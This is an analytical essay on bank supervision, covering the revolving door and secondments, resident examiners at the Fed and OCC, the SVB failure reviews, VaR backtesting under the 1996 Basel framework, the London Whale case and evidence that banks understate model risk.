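The revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it oversees, could make officials either more lenient or stricter. The usual objection is that they will go easy on possible employers. But a bank that wants help with an investigation will look for someone who knows how to run one, and officials who hope for such a job can show this by building and winning difficult cases.

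Comparing penalties for similar offences could help distinguish these two hypotheses. Officials who later join the industry should have imposed lighter penalties than colleagues who stayed if job prospects make officials lenient, but heavier ones if the industry pays for visible skill. The comparison would need care, because ambitious people may both work harder on their cases and change jobs more often. Counting the officials who moved would not distinguish the hypotheses, since both predict that some will move.

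Much of the public argument relies on counts of officials who have moved between regulators and industry. In *Financial regulators and the private sector*, Vassalos traced the careers of senior officials who handled financial regulation at the European Commission between 2008 and 2017. Of the five officials at director level or above who had left the Commission, four went to work for the financial industry or for lobbying firms with financial clients. Six of the 27 heads of unit and seven of the 22 deputy heads had previously worked for the industry.

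Vassalos published this research with Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The research's count of past industry jobs is generous, including one at a law firm that ended in 1982 and two at a Brussels think tank. Vassalos suggests that officials' closeness to finance could help explain why the EU's reforms after the 2008 crisis were so limited. That is possible, but governments had their own reasons to protect their banks, and he does not compare the decisions of officials who moved with those of officials who stayed.

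One career in his account shows how hard it can be to sort people into regulators and industry. The British Treasury seconded an official to the Commission in 2009 to work on financial regulation. Deutsche Bank hired him in 2011 as its chief lobbyist on securities markets. He then returned to Brussels to advise the EU's finance commissioner, and in 2017 he joined the FCA. The official's only secondment was between two public bodies, so no rule about lending staff between banks and regulators would have applied to it.

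Vassalos also cites a study of what officials did in office, which is more informative than a count of job moves. It found that between 1973 and 2005, central bankers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, deregulated significantly more if they had worked in the financial industry. However, the study offers little evidence on whether officials acted in the hope of a future job. A government that wants to deregulate may also appoint a banker to do it, in which case the appointment is partly a result of the policy.

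This finding is compatible with those Pagliari mentions, that firms prefer to hire tougher supervisors. Someone who has spent years at a bank may sincerely believe in lighter rules, and an examiner who has never worked at a bank may be strict because they hope to be hired by one.

All this evidence is about people who changed employers, which a secondee has not done. Her firm still decides on her next promotion, so she does not need to impress a future employer. She may gain little from appearing tough, since her firm may value her more for knowing how the regulator thinks. Any softening effect could therefore well be stronger in a secondee than in a permanent official. But a secondee probably seldom takes the final decision, which limits the damage she can do. It also makes the effect hard to measure, because researchers can attribute few penalties to her. Career studies therefore leave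 open whether secondees make a regulator more lenient, and whether they make it more competent.

### Influence without a motive

A secondee can change a regulator's mind without wanting anything in return. Kwak, quoted in CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* (2016), notes that in financial regulation several groups usually offer competing and plausible ideas of the public interest. When the evidence does not settle an issue, officials have to rely partly on whose judgement they trust. That trust can depend on a shared group, status and personal acquaintance, the three influences behind his idea of cultural capture.

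A secondment can supply all three. The secondee works alongside the regulator's officials on the same problems. Her firm may pay more than the regulator does, and it carries more prestige. *Cultural change in the FCA, PRA & Bank of England* (Spicer, Lindley and colleagues, 2016) reminds banks that regulators are not always the "B team". After she goes back, the officials who worked with her have a friend at the firm they can call.

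Supervisors sometimes take on the industry's view of their job. Robert Jenkins, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, writes in the foreword to Pagliari's book that before the crisis some supervisors came to regard banks as "clients". He blames beliefs that politicians and regulators shared at the time, for example that markets would discipline banks and that London had to compete for their business through light regulation. Spicer and colleagues describe the boards of the British regulators then as dominated by people with industry experience, but add that politicians encouraged light regulation. It is therefore difficult to say how much the boards' backgrounds contributed.

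Jenkins himself spent 34 years running bank trading rooms and investment firms, and he now dismisses the banks' case against higher capital requirements as false. A career in finance evidently does not fix a person's opinions, and it may help them see through arguments that outsiders find impressive. That is one of the better reasons to second people from industry.

People inside the system mostly deny that capture is a serious problem. In 2015, consultants for CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, interviewed 51 people who worked in the industry and 22 regulators. Only one of the 73 believed that the industry or individuals could capture regulators, and nobody could fully describe a case in which an industry representative had set out to corrupt the process. Most thought that more contact between regulators and firms led to better regulation.

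These interviews are reasonable evidence that outright corruption is rare. They are much weaker evidence that cultural capture is rare, because it requires no intent and the people affected would think they were agreeing with sensible colleagues. The PRA's survey of the firms it supervises has a similar limit. In 2025, 95% of respondents agreed that they had an effective relationship with the PRA, and Woods conceded that some readers might be sceptical of this result. A firm could give that answer about a supervisor who is easily persuaded as well as about one who is competent and fair.

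### Safeguards and their limits

Recusal, which keeps a secondee out of any matter involving their employer, deals with the most obvious conflict. CFA Institute recommends that regulators review their conflict-of-interest policies regularly and seldom grant exceptions, and that firms write their own rules on how staff should deal with regulators. But recusal covers only the secondee's own employer, so a secondee from a bank can still persuade colleagues on other teams to give all banks' models the benefit of the doubt.

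A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain jobs for a time after they leave, and its effect depends on how long it lasts. Charlie McCreevy, the EU commissioner responsible for financial services until 2010, tried to join a new London bank that year, but the Commission objected. According to Vassalos, he joined a derivatives business of Bank of New York Mellon a week after his obligation to report new jobs expired.

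An ordinary cooling-off rule would defeat the purpose of a secondment, since the firm lends its staff on the understanding that they will come back. A regulator could instead restrict what secondees do on their return. For example, it could bar them for a year from handling their firm's dealings with the regulator or advising clients on matters they worked on during the secondment. The regulator would have to trust the firm to apply these restrictions, and the firm would lose some of the benefit it had hoped for.

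Mixed teams are a more direct answer to cultural capture. Vassalos found that very few of the Commission's financial regulators had worked in academia, trade unions, campaign groups or companies outside finance, and Spicer and colleagues want politicians to appoint regulators' boards from a wider range of backgrounds. Ordinary supervisory teams can be mixed in the same way. If a secondee from a bank works alongside a permanent examiner and, for example, an academic economist, somebody is more likely to question an assumption that bankers take for granted. The permanent examiner also learns from the secondee and stays after the secondment ends. This only works if the regulator has enough permanent staff to pair with secondees, and if they are confident enough to disagree with someone from a prestigious firm.

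A public register would let outsiders see who lends staff to whom. Britain has tended to leave such disclosure to the regulators. In an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament, the Treasury told a parliamentarian who asked about secondments to regulators elsewhere in the EU that the numbers and purposes were a matter for the independent regulators. Journalists obtained the FSA's figures for 2010 and the FCA's for 2014 through freedom of information requests. In 2025 someone used such a request to ask the Serious Fraud Office how many secondees it had taken in, which organisations they came from, who paid them and what they did. The agency confirmed that it held the information but withheld it as personal data.

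The SFO prosecutes fraud and does not supervise banks, but a financial regulator with 14 secondees would face the same privacy problem, because a firm's name and the start and end dates of a posting might be enough to identify someone. A register could omit the secondee's name and list the lending firm, the length of the posting, who paid the salary, the area of work and the firms the secondee could not work on. With a few years of these records and access to supervisory decisions, researchers could compare teams that had secondees with similar teams that had none.

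## Examiners stationed inside banks

Resident examiners move in the opposite direction from secondees, from the regulator into the bank. They often work there for years, while the regulator still pays their salaries and decides on their promotions. They can learn the business without depending on the bank for their careers, but they have to keep judging people they see every day.

### How a resident team works

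The OCC assigns full-time examiners to the largest national banks because of the vast scope of their operations, according to its large-bank handbook. An examiner-in-charge leads each team, and specialists cover areas such as lending, trading and liquidity (the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers want it). The OCC had about 620 examiners in its large-bank programme when it reorganised the work after an outside review in 2013, according to Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision*. They made up a quarter of the examiners in its three bank programmes, although most of the roughly 1,800 institutions it supervised were small.

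At the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Board in Washington sets supervisory policy and twelve regional Reserve Banks carry out examinations. The New York Fed, which oversees much of Wall Street, added about 97 posts to its supervision group in 2009, an increase of 18%, according to the Fed's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009). Many recruits came from the industry, and the memorandum warns that they can take time to develop a supervisor's perspective.

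An OCC examiner has the power to investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. In an ordinary week, examiners stationed at a bank read the risk reports its managers use, meet the people who run each business, and choose subjects for closer examination.

If an examiner decides that a bank has underestimated how fast its depositors could leave, she discusses the problem with the bank and writes it up. At the OCC, different staff review the finding before the bank receives a final conclusion, according to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019). At the Fed, the finding may become a "matter requiring attention" (MRA) or, if urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA). Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* describes both as private orders to correct a deficiency. If the bank does not comply,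 the supervisor can lower its rating or begin a formal enforcement action.

The wording of these orders affects what the bank does. In a separate 2019 review, GAO found that the Fed's written concerns often lacked complete information about a problem's cause and possible consequences. In one case, the bank responded incompletely as a result.

Supervisors keep their ratings of banks and most of their demands confidential, partly because news of their doubts about a bank could start a run on it. Outsiders therefore learn how a team of examiners performed mainly after a failure or a leak, and rarely hear about problems the examiners caught in time. This makes the cases below a skewed sample.

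Stationing examiners inside a bank should help most with knowledge that nobody writes down. An examiner who attends the same meetings for a year learns which reports managers trust, which risk officer the traders ignore, and when a small desk has started to grow. She may notice trouble months before an annual inspection would reveal it. But even with a legal right to every document, she often depends on a helpful manager to tell her which ones to request. If she annoys the bank, its staff may give her only what she asks for.

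### The Beim report and Carmen Segarra's recordings

In spring 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to investigate how its supervisors had performed before the financial crisis. *Inside the New York Fed* (PropertyCasualty360, 2014) reports that Beim had advised the New York Fed in 1997 to spend more time understanding banks' businesses and to monitor them continuously instead of relying on one year-end examination. The teams he investigated in 2009 were broadly working that way.

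Beim and eight senior staff members concluded that supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. Examiners feared contradicting their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up. His team expected the report to remain internal, so they had little reason to soften it. But they studied only one institution, and they could not show that working inside banks had caused the deference, since examiners based at the Fed would have answered to the same superiors.

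Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in the wave of expert hiring that followed. Her superiors placed her at Goldman Sachs and asked her to examine its policies on conflicts of interest, while a shareholder lawsuit alleged such a conflict in the sale of the energy company El Paso. She reached a negative finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She sued, saying her bosses had retaliated against her for refusing to back down. A judge dismissed the case because the facts did not fit the statute she had used, without deciding who was right, according to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*. In a statement quoted by PBS, the New York Fed said it had dismissed her "entirely on performance grounds".

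Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations between November 2011 and May 2012. On the recordings, a supervisor tells her how an examiner should talk and act to succeed at the Fed. The Fed's most senior official inside Goldman calls one of the bank's deals "legal but shady", as This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* reports.

The recordings are better evidence than Segarra's memory alone, though journalists chose which parts of the 46 hours to present. They do not show whether her finding was correct. A superior who overrules an examiner may have the better argument, and an official who thinks a lawful deal is shady may have no power to stop it. The official in this case evidently understood the deal well enough to dislike it, so more expertise might not have changed his response.

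Dudley told senators in 2014 that supervision was stronger than ever. The Fed's Board announced a review of whether examiners' views reached their superiors, according to ProPublica's *Fed Tapes*. Goldman reportedly decided to ban employees from trading individual shares and bonds in certain situations, so publicity may have prompted the bank to act in an area where Segarra had pressed it.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the delay between knowing and acting

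Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California had put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, which lost market value as interest rates rose. Because 94% of its deposits were uninsured, most customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion after-tax loss from selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on 10 March (ANI, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*).

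The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) within seven weeks of the bank's failure. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2022, supervisors had announced a plan to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they did.

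Barr concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable SVB had become as it grew, and that when they did identify weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The first failing was one of knowledge or judgement, and a better mathematician on the team might have helped. Correcting the second required someone willing and authorised to set a deadline and punish the bank for missing it.

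SVB is an imperfect test of stationing examiners inside banks, because during much of its growth it was in the Fed's programme for regional banks, which are supervised more lightly than a firm like Goldman. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) examined SVB's move to the programme for larger banks and concluded that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth and complexity.

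Officials still disagree about why the supervisors were slow. Barr partly blamed the looser rules and changed supervisory policy that followed a 2018 law. Staff felt they needed more evidence than before, which delayed some actions and prevented others. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded him as vice chair for supervision, commissioned another review from the consultancy Starling and announced its first findings in September 2026. Starling concluded that staff knew or should have known about SVB's main vulnerabilities by March 2022, a year before it failed. It blamed unclear decision-making authority and a long-standing culture in which some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain. It rejected the 2018 changes as a cause, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026).

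Starling's phrase "knew or should have known" does not establish how much of the problem was ignorance. Its account also warrants caution. The Fed had not released the full report when Bowman spoke, and the first instalment mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to Starling's connections with Randal Quarles, who ran supervision at the Fed when it loosened the rules.

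Beim's work gives Starling some support because it described a similar fear of acting at the New York Fed nine years before the 2018 law. But Beim studied a different Reserve Bank from the one in San Francisco that supervised SVB, and a later policy could still have made an old habit of caution worse. The Barr and Starling reviews both found that supervisors failed to act soon enough on weaknesses they had seen, but differ on who or what made them so cautious.

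### Rotation, distance and comparison between banks

In 2013 the OCC invited current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, and a former International Monetary Fund staff member, to review its work. They recommended setting up a formal rotation of examiners and moving resident teams to shared OCC offices.

In its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014), the OCC agreed to move large-bank examiners to another bank every five years in cities with several large banks. Rotation limits friendships between examiners and bankers and brings in a new person to examine old assumptions. It also loses some of the knowledge that justified stationing examiners there. An examiner who needs a year to understand a complicated bank would have four productive years there under a five-year rotation, but only one under a two-year rotation.

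The OCC planned to reduce the number of resident examiners, but in December 2017 its new head, Joseph Otting, dropped the plan to move them out of the banks as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. Moving examiners would not necessarily make them independent, because they would still spend their days talking to the same bank's staff.

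The 2013 reviewers also favoured horizontal reviews, in which a regulator asks several banks the same question at once. If five banks expect to lose a fifth of their uninsured deposits in a crisis and a sixth expects to lose almost none, the sixth needs to explain why. An examiner can spot the difference without knowing the right answer, so comparison partly makes up for limited expertise. Comparison works less well when all the banks make the same mistake. The reviewers also expected horizontal reviews to ease shortages of specialists, who could work on several banks in less time (OCC (2013)).

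Another remedy is to move important decisions away from the examiners closest to the bank. The reviewers wanted the OCC to refer matters such as large acquisitions to central committees. The Fed already had a programme for the largest institutions that drew staff from the Board and several Reserve Banks. Central staff have fewer ties to any one bank and can see how similar banks behave, but each extra layer of review takes time and makes it easier for everyone to assume that somebody else will decide.

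GAO examined how the Fed and the OCC protect against regulatory capture. In *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), GAO criticised the Fed for not finishing its agency-wide framework for managing risks, including capture. The Fed replied that it already managed the risk of capture effectively. Two years later, GAO found that the OCC did not require examiners to record key discussions with bankers, even though these could influence whether the agency acted. The OCC also had a policy of deleting drafts of supervisory documents, and it did not require staff to check its conflict-of-interest data when choosing an examination team.

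Without notes or drafts, nobody can later trace how a strong finding became a weak one, which was the central issue in the dispute over Segarra. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations and appeared to agree with only one, according to RegReport's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019). GAO checked policies and controls but did not measure whether rotated or relocated examiners found more problems, so the case for these remedies still rests mostly on plausible reasoning.

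### The Fed's new rules for examiners

In late 2025 the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to procedures and paperwork. Bowman had argued that minor shortcomings distracted them. SVB's 31 open findings lend that argument some support, since a long list can make the most important problem easy to miss.

*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) set out the revised instructions in April. To issue an MRA on safety grounds, staff must now determine in good faith that a deficiency has caused significant harm to the bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank did not correct it. An enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, or actual abnormal harm. Staff must have enough evidence to make their estimate plausible.

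SVB's losses would probably have met the MRA standard by the time it failed. Guynn and Williams count a loss as significant if it would leave a bank less than well capitalised at current market values, and Starling found that SVB's unrealised losses exceeded its capital. The standard would have been harder to meet earlier, while the losses were growing and a demand from supervisors could have done more good. Supervisors who already wait for certainty may treat a new evidence requirement as another reason to wait.

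The April instructions also restrict horizontal reviews of large banks, which now go ahead only if a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. When a bank reports that it has fixed a problem, examiners must normally rely on confirmation from the bank's internal auditors if they find the auditors' work satisfactory. Examiners may repeat the check only in cases such as when the audit function is ineffective or missing. This saves time but makes examiners' ability to judge the auditors more important.

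Under one instruction, examiners should not require banks to place assets at the discount window, the Fed's emergency lending facility, in advance as a condition of borrowing later. This is in some tension with the findings on SVB, because Starling listed the bank's poor readiness to borrow from the window among the causes of its failure. Examiners could still test a bank's readiness in other ways.

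The Fed has also reduced its supervision staff. Bowman planned to cut it by roughly 30%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025). In early 2026 examiners began reviewing outstanding MRAs and MRIAs to withdraw those that did not fit the new approach.

Banks may now report examiners who break the principles to senior Fed officials. This can protect banks from unreasonable examiners, but it also lets them put pressure on reasonable ones. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites unnamed people who said supervisors had sidelined some examiners or taken them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, warned that staff would learn that pushing harder on banks leads to reprimands and lost promotions. The anonymous accounts are hard to verify, but Beim worried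 about the same incentive in 2009.

Bowman has also added monthly reports that let examiners take unresolved concerns directly to senior supervisors. In October 2026 she announced five supervisory regions, each with one leader accountable for all its work. She blamed the Fed's many committees for giving officials "plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Examiners will keep their locations and their banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). A single leader could act on an examiner's warning faster than a committee, but could also block it without anyone else's agreement.

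## Checking banks' trading models by their results

Even after years inside a bank, an examiner may be unable to rebuild the model its traders use to measure risk. But she can check it by backtesting, which means comparing the model's risk estimates with actual results. Supervisors made backtesting part of international bank rules in 1996. The Basel Committee had proposed a standard way of measuring trading risk in April 1993, and banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee agreed, provided that banks met conditions on how they manage risk and backtested their models.

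### What a VaR figure claims

Let L be a portfolio's loss over the next day, with a gain counting as a negative loss. The one-day VaR at 99% confidence is the smallest amount v for which

P(L > v) ≤ 1%.

Suppose a portfolio is worth $1 billion, and its daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, or $10 million. In a normal distribution, 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the VaR is 2.33 × $10 million, or $23.3 million. Many banks instead apply the market movements of each of, say, the past 500 days to today's portfolio, which avoids assuming a normal distribution. The VaR is then roughly the fifth-largest of the resulting losses.

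Either way, the bank has to decide how far back its data should go and how closely to assume different markets move together, and each choice can change the VaR. VaR also doesn't measure how large the losses will be on the worst days. Two portfolios can both have a VaR of $23.3 million even if one would lose $25 million on a very bad day and the other $500 million.

### The backtest of 1996

The Basel Committee set out the test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day the bank compares its one-day VaR with the day's trading result, and a loss larger than the VaR is called an exception. Every quarter the bank counts the exceptions from the past twelve months, about 250 trading days. A correct model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions a year.

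In simplified form, the bank's capital requirement was its ten-day VaR times a multiplier that depended on the number of exceptions. Scaling the example's one-day VaR by the square root of ten, a common approximation, gives a ten-day VaR of about $74 million. With the basic multiplier of 3, the bank needs $221 million of capital. Five exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.4 and the requirement to about $251 million, and ten raise them to 4 and $295 million.

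The table shows the multiplier for each result and how often each of three models would produce that result. The first model is correct, so its VaR covers 99% of days. The other two are meant to cover 99% but cover only 98% and 97%.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | True coverage 99% | True coverage 98% | True coverage 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
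| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

In the green zone, the supervisor normally does nothing. In the yellow zone, the multiplier should rise unless the bank can show that its model is sound, so the supervisor doesn't have to prove an error in a model that the bank understands better. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic, and the bank has to start improving the model immediately. If the fault is serious enough, the supervisor can forbid the bank to use the model to calculate its capital requirement.

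### What a count of exceptions can detect

The percentages come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of k exceptions in 250 days when each day has the same probability p of producing one:

P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 0.01, so the chance of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%, and the chance of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴⁹, or 20.5%. Adding the chances of two, three and four brings the total to 89.2%, so a correct model has about an 11% chance of falling outside the green zone. For a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should, p is 0.02, and the same sum gives a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone.

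If a supervisor oversees 100 banks, of which 80 have correct models and 20 have models with 98% coverage, about nine of the correct models and eleven of the faulty ones will leave the green zone in an average year. The supervisor then has to investigate 20 banks, almost half of which did nothing wrong, and misses nine faulty models. Moving the boundary would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, which is why the Basel Committee rejected a single pass mark.

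The test is much better at catching large errors. A model with 95% coverage would stay in the green zone in only about one year out of 200. But fairly small differences in coverage can involve a lot of money. If results follow a normal distribution, a VaR that covers 97% of days is 1.88 standard deviations, instead of the 2.33 needed to cover 99%, so the bank reports about a fifth less risk than it should.

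The calculation also assumes that an exception on one day does not make another more likely the next, which is often untrue in a crisis. FX Markets' *Fortunes of VAR* reports that market swings after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine caused exceptions in the VaR models of large European banks. Risk managers there thought it unfair that their capital requirements might rise as a result. Their objection was reasonable, because ten exceptions in one turbulent month may have a single cause. The Committee foresaw this and allowed supervisors to respond differently, but only in extraordinary circumstances. A supervisor who does so too readily would be waiving the penalty just when banks are losing most.

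The test also depends on what counts as a trading result. Fees from customers can hide trading losses, and trades made during the day can cause losses that the model was not meant to predict. The Committee therefore urged banks to run the test twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had if the previous evening's positions had stayed unchanged. It also wanted banks to explain each exception. A bank might have misreported an overseas office's positions, left out a source of risk, or been unlucky. Someone at the regulator needs to know enough to judge whether the explanation is plausible, so backtesting reduces the need for expertise but doesn't remove it.

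The Committee has since replaced the 1996 document. Its newer standard bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which, unlike VaR, reflects how bad those days are. Banks still test their models by counting VaR exceptions, because checking an average of rare losses takes much more data than counting how often a loss passes a threshold.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One trader took such large positions that others nicknamed him the London Whale. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the case in its report *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

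In January 2012 a rise in the portfolio's VaR pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days. The bank temporarily raised the limit, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model. The office's reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions. The traders then added heavily to those positions. In May the bank disclosed losses of about $2 billion and returned to the old model, which nearly doubled the office's published average VaR for the first quarter. Losses for the year reached at least $6.2 billion.

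JPMorgan's own investigators found that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which someone copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. In 1996 the Basel Committee had used almost the same mistake, a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225, as an example of a basic error in a model.

The OCC had a resident team at the bank, and the bank notified it of both the breach and the new model's expected effect. According to the Senate report, the OCC questioned neither at the time. It was also slow to notice that the bank had left some of the investment office's figures out of its regular reports, and when newspapers wrote about the trades in April, it at first accepted the bank's assurances. Even without finding the spreadsheet error, an examiner could have asked why the reported risk had halved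 when the positions had not.

A backtest of the portfolio alone could have caught the problem quickly. If the old VaR was right and results followed a normal distribution, losses should have exceeded the new one on about 12% of days, or roughly 30 times a year, so five exceptions would have taken about two months on average. The official test could not have been that quick, because it covered the whole bank, where profits elsewhere could offset the portfolio's losses. The Senate report also found that the traders had put overly favourable values on their positions as losses grew, and a backtest doesn't work if the people whose model is being tested can also adjust the results.

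### Whether banks understate their risk

Showing that banks tend to underestimate risk takes more evidence than one careless spreadsheet. Researchers can look for this tendency by checking whether the errors are larger when a bank has more to gain from them. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) reports that a fall in a bank's equity capital led to substantially more VaR exceptions in the following quarter. A low VaR is most useful to a bank that is short of capital, because it lets the bank keep trading without raising money from shareholders. A 2014 draft reported that a one-standard-deviation fall in capital tripled the number of exceptions. The published abstract does not repeat that figure, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the effect than on its size.

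Turbulent markets can both reduce a bank's capital and cause exceptions, even if nobody has altered the model. To rule out this innocent explanation, Begley and colleagues used a jump in the Basel rules that changes how much a bank can expect to gain by under-reporting. Their results still suggested that banks were deliberately saving capital. The under-reporting was worst when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

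The 1996 multipliers may have been too low to deter banks from understating their VaR. The model with 98% coverage gives a VaR about 12% too low. Its average multiplier is 3.32, compared with 3.05 for a correct model (weighting each multiplier in the table by its probability). If results follow a normal distribution, a bank using the 98% model therefore needs about 4% less capital than one with a correct model, even if the supervisor applies every increase. The saving is about the same at 97% coverage. This simple calculation leaves out the cost of an investigation and the risk of losing permission to use the model, which may deter a bank more than the multiplier does.

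Credit risk models predict how many borrowers will default. They are harder to check by results than trading models, which make a new forecast every day. A credit model typically estimates the chance of default over a year, and most borrowers do well or badly together as the economy changes, so a supervisor may need many years of data to recognise a bad model.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied German banks' loans after Germany let banks choose between internal models and standard risk weights in 2007. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, especially those that gained more by doing so. In their 2014 working paper, they found that the models' predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low, so a group of loans with a predicted rate of 2% would have a true rate of 2.5% to 3%.

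Such a gap could come from honest mistakes, particularly since the financial crisis began soon after the change. But the 2014 paper also found that banks charged higher interest on loans under the model-based approach, even though their models rated those loans as less risky. This suggests that loan officers knew the loans were riskier than the figures sent to the supervisor showed.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of banks that had lent to the same borrower through a syndicate, a group of banks that share one loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower, so differences between the banks' customers cannot explain the result. A supervisor can make the same comparison in a horizontal review, without waiting to see which borrowers default.

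The three studies cover different countries and kinds of risk, and all found lower risk estimates where banks had more to gain. This is fairly strong evidence of bias, but a supervisor cannot use it to determine whether a particular bank has cheated.

### Examining the model itself

A backtest may show that something is wrong, but finding the cause usually takes someone who can read the model. Supervisors employ quantitative specialists for this and compete with banks to hire them. Models far outnumber these specialists, so regulators also expect each bank to check its own models.

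American regulators' 2011 guidance on how banks should do this centred on "effective challenge", which means that qualified people who did not build a model should criticise it and have enough authority to get it changed. JPMorgan's reviewers approved its new VaR model in 2012 even though the office had not finished the improvements they had asked for. They evidently lacked the authority or the will to hold it back.

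In April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). It keeps effective challenge and still calls for expertise, independence and influence. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks should normally check a model before they first use it, but the guidance allows them to use it first if the business need is urgent and they take extra care, for example by limiting how they use it. JPMorgan's office was also in a hurry in January 2012, because it had exceeded its limit.

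The agencies also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who finds a weak review may therefore have to show that it endangers the bank before demanding a better one. The agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and tell banks to work out suitable controls themselves.

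The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, sent its own investigators instead. After the financial crisis, critics complained that banks' models produced different results for reasons unrelated to risk and that outsiders could not understand how the models worked, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2021). The ECB and national supervisors started the targeted review of internal models (TRIM) at the beginning of 2016, and the ECB published the results in April 2021 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB project report on TRIM*, 2021). The review took 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, and the ECB called it the largest project its supervisors had carried out. They still could not examine every model and concentrated on the topics they thought most likely to produce unjustified differences.

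The investigators reported more than 5,000 findings, an average of 25 per investigation. About a third of them had a material effect on a bank's capital requirement or on how it governed and controlled its risks. The ECB (2021) ordered banks to correct the problems by fixed deadlines. This raised risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are) by 12%, or about €275 billion, for the models it investigated. At the basic minimum of 8%, the increase requires about €22 billion more capital. GlobalCapital reported that the review would reduce banks' main capital ratio by 0.71 percentage points.

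If the banks' errors had been random, correcting them should have raised some requirements and lowered others, with little overall change. A 12% increase fits the studies' finding that banks tend to underestimate risk. It is weaker evidence than the studies, because supervisors look hardest for understated risk and may add a margin of caution when unsure.

The review also found serious faults in how banks calculated VaR, according to the ECB's answers to questions about the project. European rules already required banks to backtest these models, so the faults had persisted despite years of counting exceptions. Supervisors found them by reading the models, which took about five years and an exceptional number of skilled people. Banks also keep changing their models, so the supervisor has to keep reviewing them.

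### Limiting what a model can save

The Basel Committee's reforms of December 2017 included an output floor, which limits how far a bank's models can lower its capital requirement, even if no one finds a fault in them. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its models and again with the regulator's standard method, and the figure it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

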